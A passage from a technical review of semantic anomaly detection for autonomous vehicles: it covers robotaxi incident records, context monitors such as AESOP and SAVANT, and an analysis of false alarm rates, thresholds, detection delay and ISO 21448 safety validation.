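| School buses | 3,067 | 12 citations and one earlier event without a citation |
| Flooded road | 3,791 | 1 |
| Construction zones | 3,871 | 13 |

The incidents also aren't independent, because cars in a fleet share software. The same defect can cause several incidents on the same day, as with the two collisions in Phoenix and the seven cars in the Bay Area, so counting each car separately counts one defect more than once.

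Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passings of school buses before the recall, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), while Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect. These figures count different things and can both be right, because some passings may have had another cause or gone without a citation. A later passing in Austin on 25 March, described in Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, adds to the total, but it is unclear whether the original defect caused it.

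Where an incident happens strongly affects whether anybody records it. School buses in Austin carry cameras that photograph passing cars. Firehouse's *Waymo Car Blocks Dallas First Responders from Getting to Explosion* describes body camera footage of an empty Waymo partly blocking the route of fire crews to a gas explosion. When a car brakes briefly for a billboard on an empty road, nobody is there to witness it or issue a citation. The lack of official reports about billboards is therefore weak evidence that such braking is rare.

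San Francisco's incident reports are hard to turn into a rate. SFMTA counted 92 incidents of driverless cars blocking traffic lanes between 29 May and 31 December 2022, but assumed that there were others it had not heard about, because most happened at night with few people around. It also warned that the low number of complaints about Waymo might reflect fewer miles driven. Cruise had withheld its mileage from the public version of its filings. The fire department wrote many more reports over the following months, but the cars were also driving more, and firefighters may have become more willing to report incidents.

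In a September 2023 presentation, the county transportation authority reported about three million driverless miles in the city for Cruise and one million for Waymo, with more than 600 cases of interference with traffic, transit or emergency services (SFCTA, 2023). If the two figures cover the same period, that is about one case per 6,700 miles. Many of these cases were cars stopped in the wrong place, so the rate is little help in estimating how often hoses, wires or misread signs cause problems. The combined four million miles is also less than the city's total traffic covers in a day (about six million), so failures that happen once in tens of millions of miles might not have appeared at all.

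Five other vehicles also passed the Austin bus on 12 January. That doesn't excuse the Waymo, but it shows that a count of robotaxi violations alone can't establish whether robotaxis are worse than human drivers.

These cases show that a car can fail after detecting the relevant object, and that this has happened with more than one company's software. They can't show what share of failures involve recognised objects, especially since anyone looking for examples of such failures will pick the incidents that fit. SFMTA asked the state to collect the number of unplanned stops and the miles driven, which would give a rate for stops. Sorting failures by cause would also require the software's labels and predictions at the time, and of these cases, only the Tempe crash has a detailed public record of both.

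## Methods that judge a scene's context

A context monitor judges whether a whole scene is appropriate or safe. Nobody can list every acceptable arrangement on a road, so developers have instead tried comparing new scenes with a store of ordinary ones and using the general knowledge of a language model.

### Comparing a scene with stored ordinary ones

AESOP, the method in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, uses both. The name refers to the fable of the tortoise and the hare, because the method pairs a slow model with a fast one. For a car, it works as follows:

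1. Engineers collect observations from ordinary drives that went well. An object detector lists the objects in each one, and software puts the list into a short text that also describes the vehicle and its task.
2. A language model converts each text into an embedding, and the system stores them all.
3. On the road, the system embeds each new observation in the same way and compares it with the stored ones.
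4. If even the closest stored scenes are too different, the system raises an alarm.
5. Only then does a larger language model read the description and decide whether to carry on or to start one of several prepared fallback manoeuvres. While it works, the planner keeps to paths from which those manoeuvres are still possible.

The simplest score for a new embedding e is

s(e) = −maxᵢ cos(e, eᵢ)

where the eᵢ are the stored embeddings and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In most of the experiments, the team used the five closest stored scenes instead of only the closest.

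To set the threshold, the system scores each stored scene against all the others and takes the 95th percentile of the scores. If a scene were also compared with itself, it would match perfectly, so every stored scene would score −1, the threshold would be −1, and almost any new scene would raise an alarm. With a threshold of −0.90, for example, a new street whose best match has a similarity of 0.93 scores −0.93 and passes, while a scene of a truck carrying traffic lights, with a best match of 0.84, scores −0.84 and raises an alarm.

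Engineers need no examples of anomalies to set this threshold, and if new drives resemble the stored ones, about 5% of ordinary observations will exceed it. But an alarm means only that the scene is unfamiliar. In a test of AESOP on a real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the first stage's alarm. The language model judged the keyboard harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

### AESOP in simulated traffic

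The team tested the first stage on the billboard and truck scenes that Elhafsi and colleagues had built in the CARLA simulator. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal cases that pass without an alarm.

| Method | Input | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP with Mistral embeddings | Corrected object list | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
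| AESOP with MPNet embeddings | Corrected object list | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| AESOP with CLIP embeddings | Image | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4 | Object list | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4V with step-by-step reasoning | Image | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The result in the first row depends on corrections to the lists of detected objects. The object detector, OWL-ViT, often described CARLA's real stop signs as "an image of a stop sign", so the team deleted false detections and added the anomaly wherever the detector had missed it. With the uncorrected lists, Mistral's accuracy was about 0.70. The table shows that an embedding can separate odd scenes from ordinary ones when the text describes them properly. It doesn't show that embeddings beat GPT-4, which appears to have been given uncorrected lists.

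The stored scenes also included the same routes without the odd objects, which suits a taxi that drives the same streets every day. When the team removed those routes, the false positive rate rose from 0.05 to 0.57 for CLIP and from 0.05 to 0.19 for Mistral. Unfamiliar streets looked anomalous with CLIP because its embeddings carry a lot of information about appearance, most of which a list of objects leaves out.

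The Mistral embedding was more accurate than the MPNet embedding but slower to compute. On a small computer suitable for a drone, object detection and an MPNet embedding together took about 0.05 seconds, while a Mistral embedding alone took 0.32 seconds. MPNet, which is about a sixty-fourth of Mistral's size, also became less accurate as the number of objects in the scene grew, a drawback on busy streets.

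The team tested the second stage on written scenarios for an air taxi, not on driving scenes. GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, chose one for 52% and 46%, which is close to guessing.

### Comparing patches and objects

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* applies the same idea to parts of an image, so it also shows where the anomaly is. It uses DINOv2, a model that learned visual features from 142 million unlabeled images. DINOv2 divides the image into 256 square patches and computes an embedding of 384 numbers for each.

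In the patch version, each patch gets the score

sⱼ = −max cos(patch j, stored patch)

with the maximum taken over every patch of every stored image. (The paper's own formula also takes the maximum over j, which would make an image as normal as its most familiar patch. The published heat maps show a separate score for each patch, as here.) In the object version, an object detector draws boxes, the outlining model SAM 2 traces the object in each box, and the system averages the DINOv2 embeddings inside the outline. It then compares objects with stored objects. Both versions end with a filter that deletes small flagged regions.

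The test images came from the same CARLA collection. Each cell gives recall and then the false positive rate, with the filter on.

| Scenario | GPT-4o | Patches | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights on a truck | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| Stop sign on a billboard | 0.12 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.11 |
| Strange object | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.37 / 0.18 |
| All | 0.33 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.17 |

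The patch version found more than half of the strange objects and almost none of the billboard signs. The stored scenes contained no elephants or boats but did include billboards and stop signs, so each patch of a printed sign had a close match among them. The researchers conclude that the method responds mainly to visual novelty. In some truck scenes, it ignored the lights and flagged only the truck, a Tesla Cybertruck, which was also missing from the stored scenes.

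Outlining whole objects helped with the trucks, and the object version usually marked the truck together with its lights. But the Cybertruck's unfamiliar shape may account for part of the 0.54 recall, and the same doubt applies to SCOD's result on these scenes. The billboard is the cleaner test because nothing in it is new, and the best recall there was 0.17. The researchers suggest that comparing each object in isolation loses the context, and they propose a graph of objects and their relations as a next step.

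GPT-4o, by contrast, raised few false alarms but detected few of the odd arrangements. It called a stop sign on one billboard an "important safety reminder" and judged the scene normal. That is a fair reading of the billboard, but the prompt had asked what might mislead a vehicle. In another scene, it correctly answered "anomaly" but gave the truck's bad alignment as the reason, and its only comment on the lights was that it couldn't tell their colour. This still counted as a detection. The embedding methods apparently faced a stricter rule, which required the flagged area to overlap the true one by at least 30%. That would explain why the patch version raised alarms on 33% of normal images yet scored only 0.04 on billboards.

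### Recall per image and recall per encounter

GPT-4o's 0.12 on billboards is not directly comparable with the 0.94 that the 2023 language-model monitor reached with a much weaker model, because the 0.12 was measured per image and the 0.94 per encounter, where one alarm was enough. If a billboard is in view for 20 images and a detector recognises the printed sign only in the last three, when the car is close, its recall is 15% per image and 100% per encounter.

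AESOP's figures also seem to be per encounter. In its results, SCOD and the Mahalanobis distance each have a recall of 0.40, which matches the 14 of 35 billboard and truck encounters that each caught in the 2023 experiment. If the other rows are also per encounter, AESOP's 0.95 can't be compared with the object version's 0.54 and 0.17 either.

Recall per encounter is closer to what a passenger cares about, although frequent false alarms inflate it. Recall per image penalises a monitor for missing a sign 200 metres away, even if it recognises the sign in plenty of time. Neither measures whether the alarm came before the car started to brake.

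### Asking a model about four layers of the scene

Brusnicki and colleagues do without stored scenes. SAVANT, their method, puts a fixed series of questions to a vision-language model:

1. Four separate prompts ask for descriptions of the street (its shape, surface and markings), the infrastructure (signs, signals and barriers), the movable objects (vehicles and people) and the environment (weather, light and visibility).
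2. Software joins the four answers into one description.
3. The model receives the image again, together with the description. It looks for anomalies in each layer, then for conflicts between layers, and answers "normal" or "anomalous" with a reason.

The table shows results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on a test set of 1,020 real images. The false positive rates were calculated from recall and precision, assuming half of the images are anomalous, because the paper does not report them.

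| Prompt | Queries | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 1 | 0.62 | 0.79 | about 0.16 |
| Free description, then question | 2 | 0.66 | 0.85 | about 0.12 |
| Four layers in one prompt, no description | 1 | 0.94 | 0.71 | about 0.38 |
| Full SAVANT | 5 | 0.90 | 0.82 | about 0.20 |
| Full SAVANT with tuned prompts | 5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | about 0.13 |

Just mentioning the four layers produced most of the gain in recall, raising it to 0.94, but the model then flagged more than a third of the normal images. Writing the descriptions first removed about half of those false alarms but lowered recall by four points. A tool that automatically rewords prompts and picks examples removed some more of the false alarms.

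The bare question was "Is this traffic scene anomalous? Yes or No." It didn't explain what the researchers meant by "anomalous", so some of the improvement may come from telling the model what to look for rather than from the structure.

The structure helped less with other models. Full SAVANT raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model, from 75% to 80%. The 32-billion version's recall rose from 0.53 to 0.74, but its accuracy rose only from 62% to 64%, because it mostly just labelled more scenes anomalous. The smallest version, with three billion parameters, got worse.

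Querying Gemini five times took nearly 18 seconds per image, so Brusnicki and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL to judge the scene directly from the image. Training raised its accuracy from 55% to 93.8% and its recall from 48% to 90.8%, and the model took 0.08 seconds per image. A second version, trained to write the descriptions first, reached only 84% accuracy.

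### Where SAVANT's labels came from

These are the best figures for any context monitor on real road images, but they depend heavily on the labels. Brusnicki and colleagues started with the 9,640 images in CODA, the collection of rare road objects. Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted a description and a verdict for each image, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of them. Of these, 1,020 became the test set and the rest training data.

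Gemini 2.0 Flash is also the model in the table above. Reviewers are likely to accept a plausible draft in borderline cases, so the finished labels probably lean towards Gemini's answers and inflate its measured accuracy. The drafts also seem to have come from SAVANT's layered questions, which would favour the layered prompts over the bare question. Full SAVANT added 12 points of accuracy for Gemini and only five for the largest Qwen model, which is consistent with such a bias, although the difference could have other causes.

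The same problem affects the trained model. It learned from labels made in this way, and its score of 93.8% measures agreement with more of them. Beating Gemini's tuned 88% shows that it learned the labellers' conventions well. These scores don't show whether it would notice a stop sign on a billboard in another country. Testing that would require images that people had labelled from scratch.

Brusnicki and colleagues also compare the trained model with GPT-5 (83%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (85%). Those models received only the question, while the trained model had seen thousands of labelled examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model understands scenes better.

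The labels also cover much more than the paper's definition, which concerns relations between objects. Of the anomalous images, 18.3% have an anomaly in the environment layer, which includes poor lighting and fog, and 44.2% have one in the street layer, which covers surface conditions as well as layout. (The shares overlap because an image can have anomalies in several layers.) Recall on odd arrangements alone could be higher or lower than the reported figure.

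### A compressed model beside the driving software

A monitor in a car must either run on the car's own computer or wait for a network. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model could run once or twice a second alongside the ordinary driving software. If the model flags an anomaly, a separate fail-safe system takes over. The model can run more slowly than the main control loop because it never steers the car.

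They used Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a model that NVIDIA built from Qwen2.5-VL and trained further for robotics. For video, the observer works like this:

1. It takes five images spread over five seconds, and moves this window forward two seconds at a time.
2. The model receives the images and a short instruction to judge whether the scene violates normal driving expectations.
3. The model may produce at most three tokens (pieces of words), enough for "Normal", "Anomaly" or "Unknown". Long answers take longer to generate.

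Runwal and colleagues also quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the storage to about a quarter but makes the weights less precise.

The headline result is about 500 milliseconds per inference, down from about 25 seconds. Runwal and colleagues credit a four-bit format called NVFP4 together with FlashAttention-2, a faster way to do one of the model's main calculations. But on video, the 16-bit model with FlashAttention-2 took 485 milliseconds, so four-bit weights were not needed to reach that speed. The accuracy results cover three other formats and not NVFP4. These are the results on video:

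| Format | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 77.3% (51 of 66) | 46.7% (84 of 180) | 59.8% | 0.485 |
| INT8 (8 bits) | 75.8% (50 of 66) | 45.0% (81 of 180) | 60.6% | 0.787 |
| NF4 (4 bits) | 10.6% (7 of 66) | 10.0% (18 of 180) | 68.7% | 0.436 |

In the NF4 format, the model flagged dangerous and normal clips at almost the same rate, so its answers were nearly useless for telling them apart. It still had the highest accuracy of the three, because most clips were normal and it labeled nearly every clip normal. Labeling every clip "Normal" would have given 73.2% accuracy, higher than any of the three.

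This problem did not appear in a test on still images, where NF4 did slightly better than INT8, with a recall of 47.0% against 45.1%. Runwal and colleagues conclude that nobody should use NF4 for video in such a system. The broader lesson is to test the exact compressed model on the kind of input it will receive.

They set two goals for the observer, a precision of at least 80% and a recall of at least 90%. They consider the precision goal met because the observer reached 82.8% on still images. But 79% of those images were anomalous, so flagging every image would have given a precision of 79%. On video, precision was 38% at best. They accept that recall falls short and that the observer must not be the only safety layer.

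The data also do not closely match the problem. The still images contrast cracks and potholes with clean streets from Cityscapes, and the videos are practice clips for the British hazard perception test, in which learner drivers must spot developing dangers. Neither set was built around printed signs or lights carried as cargo, so the experiment is much better evidence about speed than about judging context.

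### Monitors that call everything an anomaly

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025) collected 12 real scenes that had caused trouble for automated vehicles, including a truck carrying traffic lights, stop signs printed on the back of a truck, and an officer directing traffic by hand. Four text-only language models read a description of each scene and answered "anomaly" every time. Such perfect recall can mean very little, because a model that labels every scene an anomaly would also achieve it.

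However, the test included no normal scenes, so a program that always answered "anomaly" would have matched the models. The descriptions also revealed the anomaly. They came from OWL-ViT, which searches for whatever phrases it is given, and one phrase was "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", which someone who already knew about the anomaly must have written. The models' confidence in that scene ranged from 18% to 85%, but it is unclear what these numbers mean.

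*SENSE-VAD* tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on 220 frames with an anomaly and 80 without. When the researchers asked whether anything dangerous or unusual needed immediate attention, the model's answer was yes for all 300, including the normal ones. When they instead asked what the car should do, its answers mentioned an anomaly for 64% of the anomalous frames and 81% of the normal frames.

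The model failed partly because the test showed it only one frame at a time. But detectors that process whole videos also did poorly. Four that rely on language models had AUROCs between 40% and 49%, slightly worse than guessing. The best of all 11 methods, which uses no language model, reached 57%.

### Newer models, and driving models that explain themselves

Almost all of these scores come from superseded models, so they can't establish what a current model would miss. GPT-4, GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models are several generations old. The newest general models in the SAVANT comparison, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025 and also have successors. The most recent model in any of the tests described here is Qwen3.8-27B, which Adejumo and colleagues used in their action-based monitor. It typically took about a minute to judge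 a clip from video alone.

In the SAVANT comparison, newer models did not always outperform older ones. On the bare question, GPT-5 scored 83% against GPT-4o's 78%, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored 68% against 74% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Opus 4.1 called a scene anomalous, it was right 95% of the time, but it identified only 38% of the anomalies. It may have applied the word only to more extreme cases, which a better prompt could change.

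Another approach builds the reasoning into the driving model. Vision-language-action models take camera images and produce both a written explanation and a path for the car. If such a model identified the stop sign as an advertisement and drove on, it would need no separate monitor for that case.

It is uncertain whether the explanation guides the driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested 13 of these models on causes and effects in real traffic scenes, including what would have happened if something had been different. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across the models, language and action had no statistical relation. Given a changed situation, most models either overreacted or kept to their planned path.

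Better training data may help. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) annotated 416,119 frames of rare driving situations, linking each decision to the objects in the image that justify it. Training on these annotations improved the reasoning and predicted paths of eight models. It also shortened their explanations, saving about a third of a second per frame.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor for this kind of model that checks whether the planned path matches the manoeuvre in the written explanation. It could catch a car that brakes when its explanation is "the sign is only a picture, continue". It would miss the error if the explanation were "stop sign ahead, stopping" and the car stopped beside the billboard, because the explanation and the path would agree.

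## Running both kinds of detector: false alarms, thresholds and delay

A car could run a class-based detector and a context monitor side by side, because each detects anomalies the other misses. Whether this would work in traffic depends on how often the pair would raise false alarms and how far the car would travel before they produced a result. Published error rates and timings allow rough estimates of both.

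### False alarms per hour

Elhafsi and colleagues tested a language-model monitor in simulated traffic. It checked the scene twice a second, or 7,200 times an hour, and flagged 22% of normal observations. If nearly all observations are normal, that gives 7,200 × 0.22 = 1,584 false alarms an hour, or one about every 2.3 seconds. At a false positive rate of 5%, a common setting in this field, there would still be 360 an hour. The rate would have to fall to 0.014% to produce only one an hour.

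This assumes that ordinary driving resembles the simulated drives, which the team built around stop signs and traffic lights. Driving on a quiet freeway would probably produce fewer alarms.

### When anomalies are rare

Brusnicki and colleagues trained a model that had a recall of 90.8% and an accuracy of 93.8% on a test set in which half the images were anomalous. With this even split, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of normal images classified correctly. That share is therefore 2 × 93.8 − 90.8 = 96.8%, which leaves a false positive rate of 3.2%. About 97% of the model's alarms in the test were correct, but this percentage falls quickly as anomalies become rarer.

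| Share of frames that are anomalous | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 0.04 |
| 1 in 100 | 22% | 3.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8% | 35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.28% | 352 |

In the last row, if 100 out of a million frames are anomalous, the model flags about 91 of them and about 32,000 normal frames.

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. At two frames a second, it corresponds to one anomaly that stays in view for five seconds about every 14 hours. The true share depends heavily on what counts as an anomaly. Brusnicki and colleagues' labels include fog and poor lighting, which are much more common than stop signs on billboards, so precision by their definition would be higher than 0.28%.

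### Waiting for several alarms in a row

Runwal and colleagues suggest starting the fail-safe system only after several consecutive detections. If errors at successive checks were independent, requiring three detections in a row would reduce a 22% error rate to about 1.1% (0.22³).

Successive images show nearly the same scene, however, so whatever caused one error is likely to cause another half a second later. In Elhafsi and colleagues' ordinary drives, the monitor flagged 46% of observations on the traffic-light routes and 9% on the stop-sign routes. Even if errors were independent within each type of route, three in a row would be over 130 times as common on the traffic-light routes as on the stop-sign routes.

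The table gives the number of checks per hour that would produce a false alarm. It compares independent errors with a simple correlated case, in which each false alarm has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of being followed by another.

| Rule | 22% rate, independent | 22% rate, correlated | 3.2% rate, independent | 3.2% rate, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1,584 | 1,584 | 230 | 230 |
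| Three in a row | 77 | 1,014 | 0.24 | 147 |
| Five in a row | 4 | 649 | under 0.001 | 94 |

With anomalies in one frame in 10,000, the three-in-a-row rule would raise the second monitor's precision from 0.28% to about 70% if errors were independent, but precision would stay below 0.5% in the correlated case. Passengers would notice fewer interruptions than these counts suggest, because the correlated alarms come in runs of five on average. At the 22% rate, there would still be about 200 separate interruptions an hour under the three-in-a-row rule.

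The rule also lowers recall. Runwal and colleagues' observer caught 77% of hazardous video windows, so if its misses were independent, it would catch three given windows in a row only 46% of the time. Correlation between windows would raise that figure, since a monitor that recognises a hazard once will probably recognise it again.

### Joining two detectors

The simplest way to use both detectors is to raise an alarm whenever either does. If their false positive rates are a and b and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

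1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Elhafsi and colleagues' monitor had a false alarm rate of 0.22, and SCOD, one of their class-based baselines, had a rate of 0.07. If their false alarms were independent, running both and raising an alarm when either fires would give a rate of 0.27, or about 1,980 false alarms an hour. With any other correlation, the combined rate would still be between 0.22 and 0.29.

The benefit of running both depends on the type of anomaly. On billboard stop signs, the monitor had a recall of 0.94 and SCOD had 0.13, so together they would reach about 0.95 if their misses were independent. That is a small gain for about 390 extra false alarms an hour. SCOD would help mainly by catching the object detector's own mistakes, which the monitor almost always missed.

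Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false alarms to about 110 an hour, but it would also reduce recall on billboards to about 0.12, which would defeat the purpose of the context monitor.

Dario and colleagues measured the same trade-off in their runway experiment. Together, their three monitors wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images. If the monitors' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 32%, so their false alarms overlapped little more than chance would predict. The trade-off was especially poor for the out-of-distribution monitor. Adding it to the other two caught errors on a further 2.2% of images but rejected correct answers on a further 10.8%, or about five correct answers for each extra error caught. Dario and colleagues consider the resulting availability too low for a safety-critical system.

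### Choosing the thresholds

A single threshold doesn't suit both anomaly types. Their scores are on different scales, so an energy of −2.68 and a cosine score of −0.84 can't share a cut-off. Using one score for both types doesn't help either, because an energy threshold low enough to catch the printed stop sign also flags real stop signs.

Elhafsi and colleagues used two settings for SCOD, one for odd scenes and a much more sensitive one for perception errors. Running SCOD twice a second at the more sensitive setting would give over 3,000 false alarms an hour.

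A developer can instead decide how many false alarms the whole system may raise and divide them between the detectors. Normal data are enough to set thresholds this way, but *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which proposes a new detection score, notes that balancing false alarms against misses requires known anomalies. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) allows for limited data by choosing a stricter threshold, so that the false alarm rate stays below its target with a stated probability.

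Such guarantees hold only while new data resemble the data used to set the threshold. Across the settings in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), thresholds set on training data gave 1.94 times the intended false positive rate. At that ratio, a planned 360 false alarms an hour would become about 700.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested this problem on lidar car detectors. They chose thresholds for rejecting uncertain detections, to keep the share of wrong detections among those accepted within a limit, and then applied the same thresholds under other conditions. When they treated each frame as independent, some thresholds chosen at near distance broke the limit at far distance, and some chosen in clear weather broke it in rain. AUROC did not fall in rain, so monitoring it would not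 have revealed the problem. The thresholds that stayed within the limit under the new conditions rejected most of the correct detections, so the planner would not have received most of those cars.

Frames from one recording are not independent, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the unit. Neither of their two datasets then had enough recordings to show that any limit was met. By a standard calculation, a team needs 299 independent recordings without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures occur in fewer than 1% of recordings, so 50 drives are too few even if they contain ten thousand frames.

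Tuning a threshold on known anomalies can improve it, but only if they resemble the ones the car will meet. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tuned 24 monitors of image classifiers and tested each against nine threats, including new classes, blur and deliberate attacks. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat being tested. When that threat wasn't known in advance, tuning on ordinary data alone worked better than adding a mixture of other threats.

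They also found that the quantity a developer maximises matters. Using the F1 score led to a threshold that rejected every test image in 116 of 864 experiments. Their preferred alternative for ordinary data was the geometric mean of recall and the share of normal cases accepted:

g = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

This measure ignores how rare anomalies are. A detector with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5% scores 0.92, while one with a recall of 0.60 and a false positive rate of 0.01% scores only 0.77. At two checks a second, the first gives 360 false alarms an hour and the second gives fewer than one. The second is clearly better for a car that brakes at every alarm.

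Thresholds are also harder to set for language models, because the same stated confidence means different things in different models. Loukas and colleagues gave four models the same driving scene, and the models' confidence in an anomaly was 5%, 6%, 10% and 90%. Developers therefore have to set the threshold again whenever they change the model.

### A cheap check followed by a slower one

A fast detector can examine every frame and pass only suspicious ones to a slower model, as AESOP does. Suppose the first stage has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, as AESOP's best version had in simulated traffic. Suppose also that the second stage catches 89% of real dangers and confirms 10% of false alarms, as GPT-4 did in AESOP's air-taxi test. If their errors are independent, the two stages together catch about 85% of real dangers and raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless frames.

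| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| False alarms per hour | 360 | 36 |
| Precision, with 1 frame in 10,000 anomalous | 0.19% | 1.7% |

These rates come from different tasks, and the first-stage figures relied on corrected object lists, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict a real car's performance.

The slow second stage can't recover anything the first stage misses. If the first stage were SCOD, the system would find at most 13% of the billboard signs, however good the second model was. To catch both anomaly types, a car therefore needs two fast first-stage detectors, with an alarm from either one starting the slow check. With a false positive rate of 5% each, they would trigger about 700 checks an hour, and the second stage would wrongly confirm about 70 of them.

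The slow model also has to answer requests as fast as they arrive. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds per answer over a network. At that speed, even 360 requests an hour would take 113 minutes to answer one at a time. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds, which would cut the total to about 19 minutes. Both models are old, and newer ones may be faster. Grouping alarms from the same scene would also reduce the number of requests.

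### Delay in metres

A car travels 13.9 metres a second at 50 km/h and 30.6 metres a second at 110 km/h.

| Delay | A system with about this delay | At 50 km/h | At 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | AESOP's object detector and small embedding model | 0.7 m | 1.5 m |
| 500 ms | Runwal and colleagues' observer | 6.9 m | 15 m |
| 5 s | A slower language model | 69 m | 153 m |
| 47 s | Adejumo and colleagues' two-stage monitor | 650 m | 1,430 m |

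Adejumo and colleagues measured the last delay on a data-centre processor and judged their clips offline. They do not claim the monitor is fast enough for live use.

Braking adds to these distances. At a deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 67 metres from 110 km/h. At 110 km/h, the total is therefore about 220 metres with a five-second delay and 82 metres with a half-second delay.

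Computing time is only part of the delay. With two checks a second, an object can appear just after a check and wait half a second for the next one. Requiring three alarms in a row adds a second, and processing the last image takes another half second. A monitor with a nominal delay of 500 milliseconds can therefore take two seconds to raise an alarm, during which a car at 110 km/h travels 61 metres. In Runwal and colleagues' video test, successive windows were two seconds apart, so a third alarm would come four seconds after the first, and a car at the same speed would travel 122 metres in that time.

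Planning for the delay, as AESOP does, can make up for some of it, usually by slowing the vehicle. In 500 simulated drone flights with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds, AESOP always reached the landing area that the model chose. A planner that ignored the delay reached it in 23% of flights, and one that looked for an escape only after the danger was confirmed reached it in 15%.

### The cost of a wrong stop

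A false alarm matters because of what the car does next. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, M the harm from ignoring a real hazard and S the harm from stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile only if

p × M > (1 − p) × S

With a precision of 0.28%, a missed hazard would have to be about 350 times as harmful as a needless stop for stopping at every alarm to be worthwhile. That could be true of a gentle slowdown on an empty street, where S is close to zero, but is much less likely for a hard stop on a freeway. This favours a graded response, in which a weak alarm makes the car slow gently and only stronger evidence makes it brake hard.

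When a billboard shows a stop sign, the monitor is supposed to prevent the car from stopping for it. If the monitor correctly flags the sign but then triggers an emergency stop, it hasn't helped. The alarm has to include an instruction for the planner to ignore the sign, because the label "anomaly" alone doesn't specify what to do.

Runwal and colleagues rate a missed hazard D and a needless fail-safe B on the A-to-D scale of ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, where D is the most demanding. They aim for 80% precision. If recall were 90% and one frame in 10,000 were anomalous, that would require a false positive rate of about 0.002%, or one false alarm every six hours at two checks a second.

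### What ISO 21448 requires

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning harm that a vehicle causes although no part of it is broken. A car that obeys a printed stop sign is a good example. The standard sets out a process and leaves the numbers to the developer. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise its steps, which would apply to the billboard roughly like this:

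1. Identify the hazardous behaviour, here a needless stop in fast traffic, and the harm it could cause.
2. Set an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that is tolerable.
3. Look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that set off the behaviour, such as a realistic sign on an advertisement.
4. If the risk is too high, change the system, for instance by adding a context monitor, and repeat the analysis with the monitor included.
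5. Test the system in known hazardous scenarios, then show that the risk from unknown ones is also acceptable.
6. Keep monitoring the risk after release.

The fourth step matters most for the monitor, because its false alarms can cause harm. In the standard's worked example, automatic emergency braking, unintended braking is considered hazardous because another car may hit the vehicle from behind or an occupant may fall. One acceptance criterion is that unintended braking should be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver.

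Suppose a country's cars travel 600 billion kilometres a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions (both figures invented), or one collision per two million kilometres. A car that averages 50 km/h and brakes hard for one false alarm an hour does so every 50 kilometres, 40,000 times as often as the criterion allows. The criterion is strict, since most needless braking doesn't cause a crash, but this car would probably fail a much looser one too. If unintended braking events occur independently at a constant rate, as the example's statistical model assumes, a developer would need about six million kilometres without any to show with 95% confidence that the criterion is met.

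An average over all roads may also hide where the monitor fails. Patel and Jung argue that a target met under one condition counts as evidence for a triggering condition only after the monitor has been tested under that triggering condition. Separate limits for different scenarios can avoid needless restrictions. In *When and How Severely* (2026), a study of driving models under sensor noise, a single noise limit was too strict for four of six scenarios.

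*ASAT* (2025) presents a method for continually adjusting a detector after release as people label new cases. The method is meant to keep false positives below a fixed limit throughout. On a fleet of cars, people would have to review enough alarms, and enough frames without alarms, to notice when the error rate had changed.
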